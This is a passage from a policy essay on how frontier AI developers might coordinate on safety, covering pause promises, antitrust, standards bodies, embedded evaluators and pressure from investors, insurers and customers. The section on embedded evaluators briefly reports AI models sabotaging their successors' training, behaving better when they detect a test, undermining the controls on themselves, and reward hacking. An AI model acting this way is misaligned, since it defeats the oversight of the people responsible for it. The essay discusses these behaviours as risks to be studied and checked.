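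The game can represent the kind of company that worries him, one that would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Suppose the company ignores the shared harm entirely, because its leaders don't believe in the danger or expect others to bear it. Against a strong rival, weak safeguards give it 3 and strong ones give it −2. Against a weak rival, weak safeguards give it 0 and strong ones give it −5. Weak safeguards are better by 5 in both cases, so only a penalty above 5 would make it choose strong ones, whatever the rival does. There is therefore no middle range of penalties in which a conditional promise could help. The company also prefers both companies being weak to both being strong, so it isn't in a dilemma.

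Others in the industry do see a coordination problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Axios also describes the obstacles: roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

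Each view may be right about some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back some work to their own disadvantage and called for common rules, as companies might if they preferred that they all have strong safety frameworks. A conditional promise between them could help, provided a single indifferent competitor couldn't void it.

It is also unclear how much restraint Anthropic would want if everyone else agreed to it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. If Amodei's answer is no, competition can't be the whole reason Anthropic rejects a pause, and promises from competitors wouldn't change its position.

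### When every company waits for the others

The most serious objection to conditional promises is that everyone can keep them while nothing improves. If Anthropic will adopt a safeguard when OpenAI does, and OpenAI will adopt it when Anthropic does, both can go without it indefinitely, and each can truthfully say it is waiting for the other. In the game's middle range, it is also a stable outcome for both companies to have weak safeguards, so a promise to match the other company doesn't by itself lead either one to strengthen them.

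One way around this is to make the promise depend on a dangerous test result instead of a rival's good behaviour. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer pause certain research and development whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too. They would resume only after someone had analysed the capability, put precautions in place and shown that the work met certain safety thresholds.

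Under this scheme, no developer has to go first out of goodwill, because a failed test is the signal for all of them to stop. However, a developer would have to report a result that halted its own work, so it would have an even stronger motive to choose easy tests or interpret the results leniently. In the weakest version, only public pressure holds developers to the pause. If that pressure amounts to a small penalty, each would be tempted to continue while the others stopped.

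Stronger versions of these promises could conflict with competition law. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the antitrust risk depends on how much commitment the scheme requires. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk, because US antitrust cases of this kind require an agreement between competitors. On that reasoning, Anthropic's appendix should be fairly safe, since the company wrote it alone. Competitors that negotiated matching clauses would face more risk, although those clauses are the most likely to overcome the waiting problem.

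Developers can also make fewer of their promises conditional. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its safety roadmap, or require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. These measures would burden the company relatively little, so it has no good reason to wait for competitors before adopting them.

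A company can partly adopt more expensive measures on its own. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the essay announcing the wait, and he said the company might lengthen its own over time. Fourteen days is a modest restriction, but it applies even if no competitor adopts one.

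## Industry standards bodies and outside evaluators

Promises between rival developers tend to fail because each developer can't see what the others are doing and loses little by breaking its word. A joint standards body could help with both problems. Its members would agree on common tests and safeguards, someone would check whether each member met them, and a member that failed would lose something it valued.

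A shared standard is also harder to change than a company's own framework. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes international standards as documents that recognised bodies approve after building a consensus and review every few years. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy in February 2026 with its board's approval, but no company can rewrite a shared standard alone. But such standards usually record practices that an industry has developed over decades, and frontier AI developers haven't been working that long.

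A body's effectiveness depends on who sets the standard, who sees the evidence and what the sanction is. Sanctions deter less when breaches are less likely to be caught, so a body that sees little of what its members do needs very harsh ones. In the game in the previous section, a developer gained 1 by choosing weak safeguards while its rival kept strong ones. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the sanction must exceed 4 to outweigh that gain. It must exceed 12 to make strong safeguards the better choice even when the rival's safeguards are weak.

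### What older industries show

Brokers, nuclear operators and chemical companies have all tried to regulate themselves. The AI developers' own plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

| Body | Who sets the standard | Who sees the evidence | What a failing member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission | FINRA's examiners | Money in fines, or the right to deal with the public |
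| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | INPO, which the operators fund and govern | Inspectors, including staff from other operators | Standing among other chief executives, and cheaper insurance |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The chemical industry's trade association | Mostly the company itself | Very little |

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. They shared a strong interest in preventing another accident, because one at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Every operator joined. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years and rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the chief executives learn at a closed meeting how their plants compare.

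Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO, thought this pressure among chief executives was a large part of its influence. He also showed the limits of that pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. Its criticism took full effect only after the federal nuclear regulator ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, having learned that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner that its senior management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

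Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and every shutdown cost the operator money. Its inspections also failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

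The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The US trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. For more than a decade it did not require outside inspection, and it did not expel companies that fell short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that US plants had to report to the government, adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The study can't rule out that members would have improved slowly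 without the programme, but it gives no evidence that the programme sped them up. However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that plants in the programme had fewer accidents, perhaps because an accident costs the company itself so much.

The main difference was that INPO's inspectors visited the plants and a bad rating had consequences, whereas a chemical company could enjoy the reputation of membership without doing much to earn it. INPO also had the support of a regulator that could close a plant.

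AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' incentives, since one company's accident can bring suspicion on all of them. But most US electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a distant operator how they ran a reactor. An AI developer that opens its laboratory to a competitor's staff may lose its lead. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has still proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals would have the expertise to run these tests, but they would also have a motive to delay each other's products.

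### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint industry body, in July 2023. Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, promised work on technical tests and a public library of solutions to support best practice. The Forum now says its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and help organisations share information.

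This can make good safeguards easier to adopt. But the Forum has no mandate to inspect or penalise its members, so it is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Members can learn from it if they want to improve, but it puts little pressure on them to do so.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, began the plan for a stronger body in July 2026, when he proposed a US-led organisation modelled on FINRA that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

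OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI safety standards body. The talks had begun before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

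The fullest account of its planned work is a Chinese summary of that report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The work on existing promises would help most with comparing frameworks. If vague words such as "sufficiently" had a common definition, an auditor could find that a developer had broken its promise.

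The plan lacks the legal backing that makes brokers obey FINRA. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm can't escape an unwelcome ruling by resigning. A government commission also supervises FINRA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI developers also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. It adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

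Stan notes that the companies have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a law, the body could refuse to certify a model or could announce that a developer had failed, but a member that expected to fail could leave first.

The working group has also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The obvious alternative is the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but that centre is weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and now reports informally to a White House office. If SAFA did its own testing, it would have more money than the centre, but it would depend on funding from the companies whose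 models it judged.

Britain's AI Security Institute could supply some of the missing expertise. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements.

Choosing people raises a similar difficulty. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal centre. Both know the subject well, but METR would be an obvious applicant for certification as an auditor and OpenAI would be among the companies inspected, so SAFA would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

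The largest gap is membership, because the three founders do not include Meta, xAI, Microsoft or any Chinese developer. SAFA would set the criteria for frontier models, and the working group expects the first round of assessments to exclude Meta and many developers of open models. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg may still not cooperate. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

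SAFA would therefore begin with the three companies that already scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's index. It might still stop each of them from loosening its framework whenever another did, but it would do little about the developers with the weakest safeguards. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was harsher, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

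One news aggregator claims that SAFA has already launched, but no established news outlet had reported a launch by 4 December 2026. Common standards did not seem to exist yet either, since Pachocki of OpenAI was still proposing them on 22 November, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026). SAFA is best regarded as a plan, and its launch is not yet overdue.

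### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Tests of a finished model provide only part of the evidence a standards body needs. Until recently, outside evaluators often got access to a model only shortly before its public release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release is too late. A model could interfere with the training of its successor long before then. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use the model, and testing the model alone can't reveal them. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that final tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach because it arose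 much earlier in development.

Its remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with the same access as an employee. Amodei made this the first of the three steps in his September essay, ahead of coordination among developers and among governments. Anthropic promised to give evaluators permanent, "employee-level access" whether or not any other developer did. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

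Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees would be a large change. An ordinary employee can read internal messages, ask colleagues awkward questions and come across problems that nobody thought to list. Permanent access matters too, because a company can make its practices look better for an inspection if it knows the dates.

### What developers have allowed so far

OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea before Amodei's essay. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany the researchers on site, where the researchers used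 company devices that never left the building.

METR and Redwood found several weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose anything it removed. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find real faults in three weeks, but it did less to help the public judge how serious those faults were.

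On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details about those two organisations' arrangements.

| Evaluator | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
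| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | Six weeks on site |
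| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on the summer pilot because readers will at least know what Apollo could not examine.

The evaluators still have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who thinks a manager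 is hiding a problem is unlikely to report it under these rules.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge. He suspects OpenAI is retreating from that pledge, because it linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI and did not mention the pledge.

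Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. Four months is not permanent, and an evaluator who needs permission to talk to staff does not have employee-like access. Developers understandably worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. But employees also leave for rivals, and developers accept that risk because they need the work done. Confidentiality agreements and company-owned devices remove much of this risk without controlling whom an evaluator may talk to.

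Anthropic's pledge is harder to judge. METR had deeper access for its November review than most outside evaluators have had, but reviewing one report is not the same as having a permanent presence. Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in general terms. Several other developers, including Google and Meta, have also agreed under the White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

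OpenAI's evaluators have no common standard for judging the company. Each investigates its own questions on terms it negotiated itself, so readers won't be able to conclude that OpenAI passed and another developer failed. SAFA could help, even without legal powers, by writing a standard contract for its member companies. The contract would give evaluators the same access at every company and let them publish their main findings and disclose any redactions, so a developer that refused these terms would stand out.

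### Do developers need an antitrust waiver?

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so without a waiver, the developers' lawyers might advise against even useful cooperation.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new rules. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat is a barrier that protects an established company from competitors.

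Other officials doubt that developers need a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work, and invited developers with concerns to discuss them. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the law already covers dangerous and untested products.

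The antitrust risk depends on what the developers want to agree on. In 2014 the two agencies advised companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans. Mondaq suggests that AI developers could similarly share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and methods of defence. Agreements on release dates, training spending or the pace of development are much riskier, because they limit what customers can buy.

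Most of SAFA's planned work appears to be on the safer side of this line, because certifying auditors and defining how to report an incident do not require rivals to discuss their launch plans. But the common limits on capability that Pachocki proposes would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, whatever its purpose.

Kanter's further claim, that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, is weaker. It holds when one company can fix a fault at a tolerable loss, but not when safety requires a delay so long that the company would lose the market to a less careful rival. That second case is the one that most concerns Amodei and Pachocki.

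Developers could get more certainty without a general antitrust exemption. Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies describe a planned collaboration and the department says whether it intends to challenge it. Companies could submit SAFA's rules for review one at a time. Only a law could create a true exemption, because a favourable letter or new guidance from the agencies describes only how the agencies themselves will act. State governments and private companies could still sue, although a court might give weight to the agencies' view.

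### Whether standards protect the largest companies

Ferguson's suspicion does not depend on a waiver. The companies that write a standard can design it to suit themselves, and smaller rivals may then have to meet it to win customers. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere has an obvious interest here, and its framework scored lowest in SaferAI's assessment, but neither fact refutes his objection.

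Cost is part of the problem, because outside assessments would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If a full set cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on assessments, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. A capability threshold would help, because most small companies don't build models dangerous enough to reach it. It would not help developers of powerful open models, who can't monitor users after giving away the weights. A standard that required such monitoring would effectively ban them from releasing those models openly. That may be the right result for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but their competitors shouldn't make that decision.

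SAFA could reduce the suspicion by giving seats to smaller developers and independent experts, publishing its reasons, and charging fees in proportion to revenue. An outside authority with the power to reject SAFA's rules would reduce it more. A government commission must approve FINRA's rules, so small brokers can object to the commission when large brokers write a rule in their own favour. This also makes it harder for large brokers to write rules that are too easy on themselves.

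## Investors, insurers and large customers

A certificate from a body like SAFA would matter more if a developer needed it to raise money, buy insurance or win a contract. Investors, insurers and customers can refuse to deal with a careless company without waiting for a law. Their influence depends on how badly the developer needs them at the time and on whether they stand to lose from its carelessness.

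### How a shareholder proposal reaches a vote

Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a shareholder who has held at least $25,000 of stock in a listed US company for one year, or $2,000 for three, can put a proposal to the other shareholders. The proposal can be up to 500 words long and must be submitted months before the annual meeting. The company must include it in the voting papers unless an exception applies, for example because the proposal concerns ordinary business. The vote is usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority, though its members then risk losing votes at their own re-election.

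Companies that wanted to keep a shareholder proposal off the ballot used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could, but the staff stopped reviewing these requests for the 2026 season. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025 and that four of them still reached the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

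The table gives the main AI proposals at three companies. The figures for Meta and Amazon come from Glass Lewis. Those for Alphabet, Google's parent, come from the database of PRI, a network of investors, and from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A yearly report on the risks of improper use of outside data in AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
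| Alphabet | An independent human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | No vote |
| Alphabet | An outside assessment of what more it could do against AI misinformation | No vote | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight written into the duties of the board's audit committee | No vote | 3.7% |
| Meta | The same report on outside data | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Amazon | A report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |

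Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Microsoft's shareholders were more receptive, casting roughly a third of their votes for a similar proposal on AI data in December 2024.

None of the proposals in the table asked a company to strengthen its frontier safety framework. The data proposal comes closest to public safety, since it covers risks to "public welfare" as well as to the company's finances. A shareholder could ask Alphabet for an independent report on whether Google DeepMind's framework meets a fixed minimum standard. Such a request would probably win more votes than one telling the board how to organise itself. Glass Lewis found that investors were reluctant to overrule directors on AI governance, and a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon got almost no votes.

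### What founders' extra votes do to the result

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of its votes, so no proposal can pass if they both oppose it. They hold most of the 835.8 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The 5.82 billion Class A shares, held mainly by the public, carry one vote each. Class B makes up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares and 58.9% of its votes.

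The proposal on AI data got 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes counted, or 12.2%. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates support among outside shareholders by assuming that all Class B votes went against the proposal. Excluding those 8.36 billion votes leaves 4.01 billion, of which the proposal got 37.6%.

The founders' votes thus hid two-thirds of the support, but most outside votes were also against the proposal. Outside support for the proposal on the audit committee's duties was only about 11.5%. By the same method, outside support for a proposal to give every share one vote was almost 96%, which shows that outside shareholders will oppose the founders when they care enough. The first obstacle for AI proposals is persuading the large funds.

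Low support can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a company may exclude a proposal that got less than 5% support in its most recent vote if shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years, less than 15% if twice, and less than 25% if three or more times. On this reading of the thresholds, Alphabet could exclude the data proposal in 2027, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that it will qualify again.

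A shareholder proposal can sometimes influence a company without passing, but the Alphabet case is weak evidence of this. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that files proposals for pension funds, complained that Alphabet's board had removed clear responsibility for overseeing AI. Alphabet answered that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That was eight months before the vote, and the committee met once that year.

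Public shareholders have even less power at Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to defeat a proposal backed by every other voter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects a majority of the directors. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, founder control ends only if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their company for 90 days, and then only after a 450-day transition.

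This arrangement stops shareholders from forcing Anthropic to weaken its safeguards, as intended, but it also stops them from forcing the company to do more. Someone who bought shares on the first day couldn't file a proposal until November 2027.

### Conditions on new money

Investors have the most leverage before they hand over the money. They could refuse to invest until a developer published a framework that met a fixed standard, or pay each instalment only after an external review. A lender could write the standard into the loan as a covenant, a promise whose breach lets the lender demand early repayment. The covenant would have to refer to a text fixed at a specific date, because otherwise the developer could comply by rewriting its own framework.

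Large investors attach conditions to their funding when something matters to them. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. That condition protected SoftBank's financial return. An investor could set a safety condition in the same way, but no prominent financing of a frontier developer is known for having one.

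Anthropic's share sale shows why an investor might hesitate to demand a stricter Responsible Scaling Policy. The company priced its shares at $83, above the range it had set eight days earlier, and they opened at $111.50. An investor who made that demand would have lost its place to someone else. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also reports that another $26 billion came from a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, and mentions no safety condition. These six were large enough to bargain. But they all make chips or sell computing power, so they profit when Anthropic trains more models, and Alphabet also develops rival models.

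Anthropic now has little immediate need to raise money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The private placement and the roughly $79 billion from the public offering bring that to about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion it must pay under purchase and lease commitments within 12 months. But those commitments total about $895 billion over the coming years. If revenue falls short, the company will have to raise more money, and investors will have more bargaining power than they had in November.

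### What a developer tells its investors

A company that lists its shares gives investors and the public information it could otherwise keep private. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its S-1 to risks, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, so its shareholders have a financial interest in how careful its rivals are.

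Anthropic was less open about what it would do to reduce the danger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the company committed to embedded evaluators but treated slowing down as something the whole industry had to do. Mowshowitz also thinks it played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that Anthropic's business plan relies on AI systems that help build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without them.

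Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the newly registered shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading investors. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic had falsely claimed to test every model for help with biological weapons, and its shares fell from $83 to $50 when the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion on the 980 million shares sold, less any part of the fall that had other causes.

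The directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly. Each of the 22 banks in Anthropic's sale therefore had a reason to check the company's safety claims. However, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2023, buyers who sue must show that their own shares came from the registered offering. That is difficult when old and new shares trade together, as Anthropic's could from the first day because employees were allowed to sell some of theirs.

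A different rule, 10b-5, covers what a company says after it has listed, including in interviews. Investors or the SEC must usually show that the company knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal crash, it had assured the public that its 737 MAX was safe, although it knew of a continuing problem with the flight-control software. A developer that called a model safe while hiding a bad test result would run a similar risk.

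The risk of a lawsuit for keeping quiet may have affected how quickly Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated-research threshold. It told the SEC on 10 November, nine days before the listing, whereas its RSP requires Risk Reports only every three to six months.

Securities law punishes dishonesty, though, and a developer can honestly disclose a weak framework. It can even reduce its legal risk by promising less. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it works to mitigate catastrophic risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", a statement a court could hardly find false. According to The State of AI, a newsletter, if a company in Anthropic's position describes the danger as bluntly as its own staff do, it gives hostile lawyers evidence, but if it plays the danger down, an employee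 may contradict it.

The law also protects only people who lose money on shares. A prospectus must cover harm to the public only if that harm would reduce the company's value. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) therefore calls for a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

### Why insurance has little effect so far

In principle, insurers are well placed to compare safety frameworks, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer could offer lower premiums to developers that passed an external review, or refuse to cover harm from a model released without required tests. US nuclear insurers similarly charged lower premiums to operators with good ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

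Lower premiums would save a large developer very little. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million and the chance of a full claim in a year is 2%. The fair premium is about $10 million. If a better framework halves that chance, the developer saves $5 million, which is less than 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and too little to make the company change a release date.

A larger policy would give a stronger incentive, but insurers may be unwilling to sell one. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers therefore have the least influence over the worst harms. Refusing cover doesn't stop a developer either, since Anthropic disclosed this gap and still raised a record amount. US law requires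 nuclear operators to carry insurance, so they can't ignore their insurers in the same way.

Insurers mostly responded to AI in 2025 by limiting what they would cover. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US policies, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. These exclusions apply to a business whichever developer's model it uses, so they don't reward a stronger framework. They may still put indirect pressure on developers, because a business that loses its cover has a reason to ask the developer to accept more of the liability.

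A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company came closer to rewarding good practice when, in 2025, it began offering insurance tied to an audit against its own safety standard. But the standard is for AI agents that businesses use, for example in customer service, and the audits cover faults such as leaked data and invented answers. A framework for catastrophic risk would need different tests and far larger policies.

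### What large customers ask for

A large customer could make a safety framework a condition of its contract. The contract might require the developer to meet a minimum standard fixed at a stated date and to report any weakening of its safeguards, and let the customer cancel if the developer failed to do either. The threat of cancellation would be credible where the customer could easily switch to another model.

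Anthropic earns about a fifth of its revenue from two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The two paid roughly $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so either could get the chief executive's attention. But if SpaceX is one of them, it is unlikely to push for strict rules, since its subsidiary xAI has one of the weakest safety frameworks in the industry.

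Ordinary corporate buyers usually ask about matters such as data protection, reliability and security certificates. Some also ask for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The auditor checks that the developer has a process for handling risks, but doesn't decide whether its risk threshold for biological weapons is too high.

US government purchasing guidance from December 2025 directed federal agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy and documents describing the model from anyone selling them a language model. The guidance was meant to keep political bias out of government systems, and it did not require a frontier safety framework.

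The Pentagon has used its buying power against safeguards. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models, and when the company refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). The label threatened Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon and with other companies that work for the military. Anthropic listed the dispute among the risks to its investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Other developers could conclude that a government customer may punish them for being stricter than their rivals.

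Cloud companies are more promising, because they resell models from several developers and could set one minimum standard for all of them. Microsoft, for example, began offering xAI's Grok models alongside OpenAI's in 2025. If it refused to host models from developers without an independently reviewed framework, xAI would lose access to many business customers. Microsoft's main reason not to do this is that those customers might follow the model to another cloud company. The rule would also have little effect on models that anyone can download and run.

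### Do investors gain from caution?

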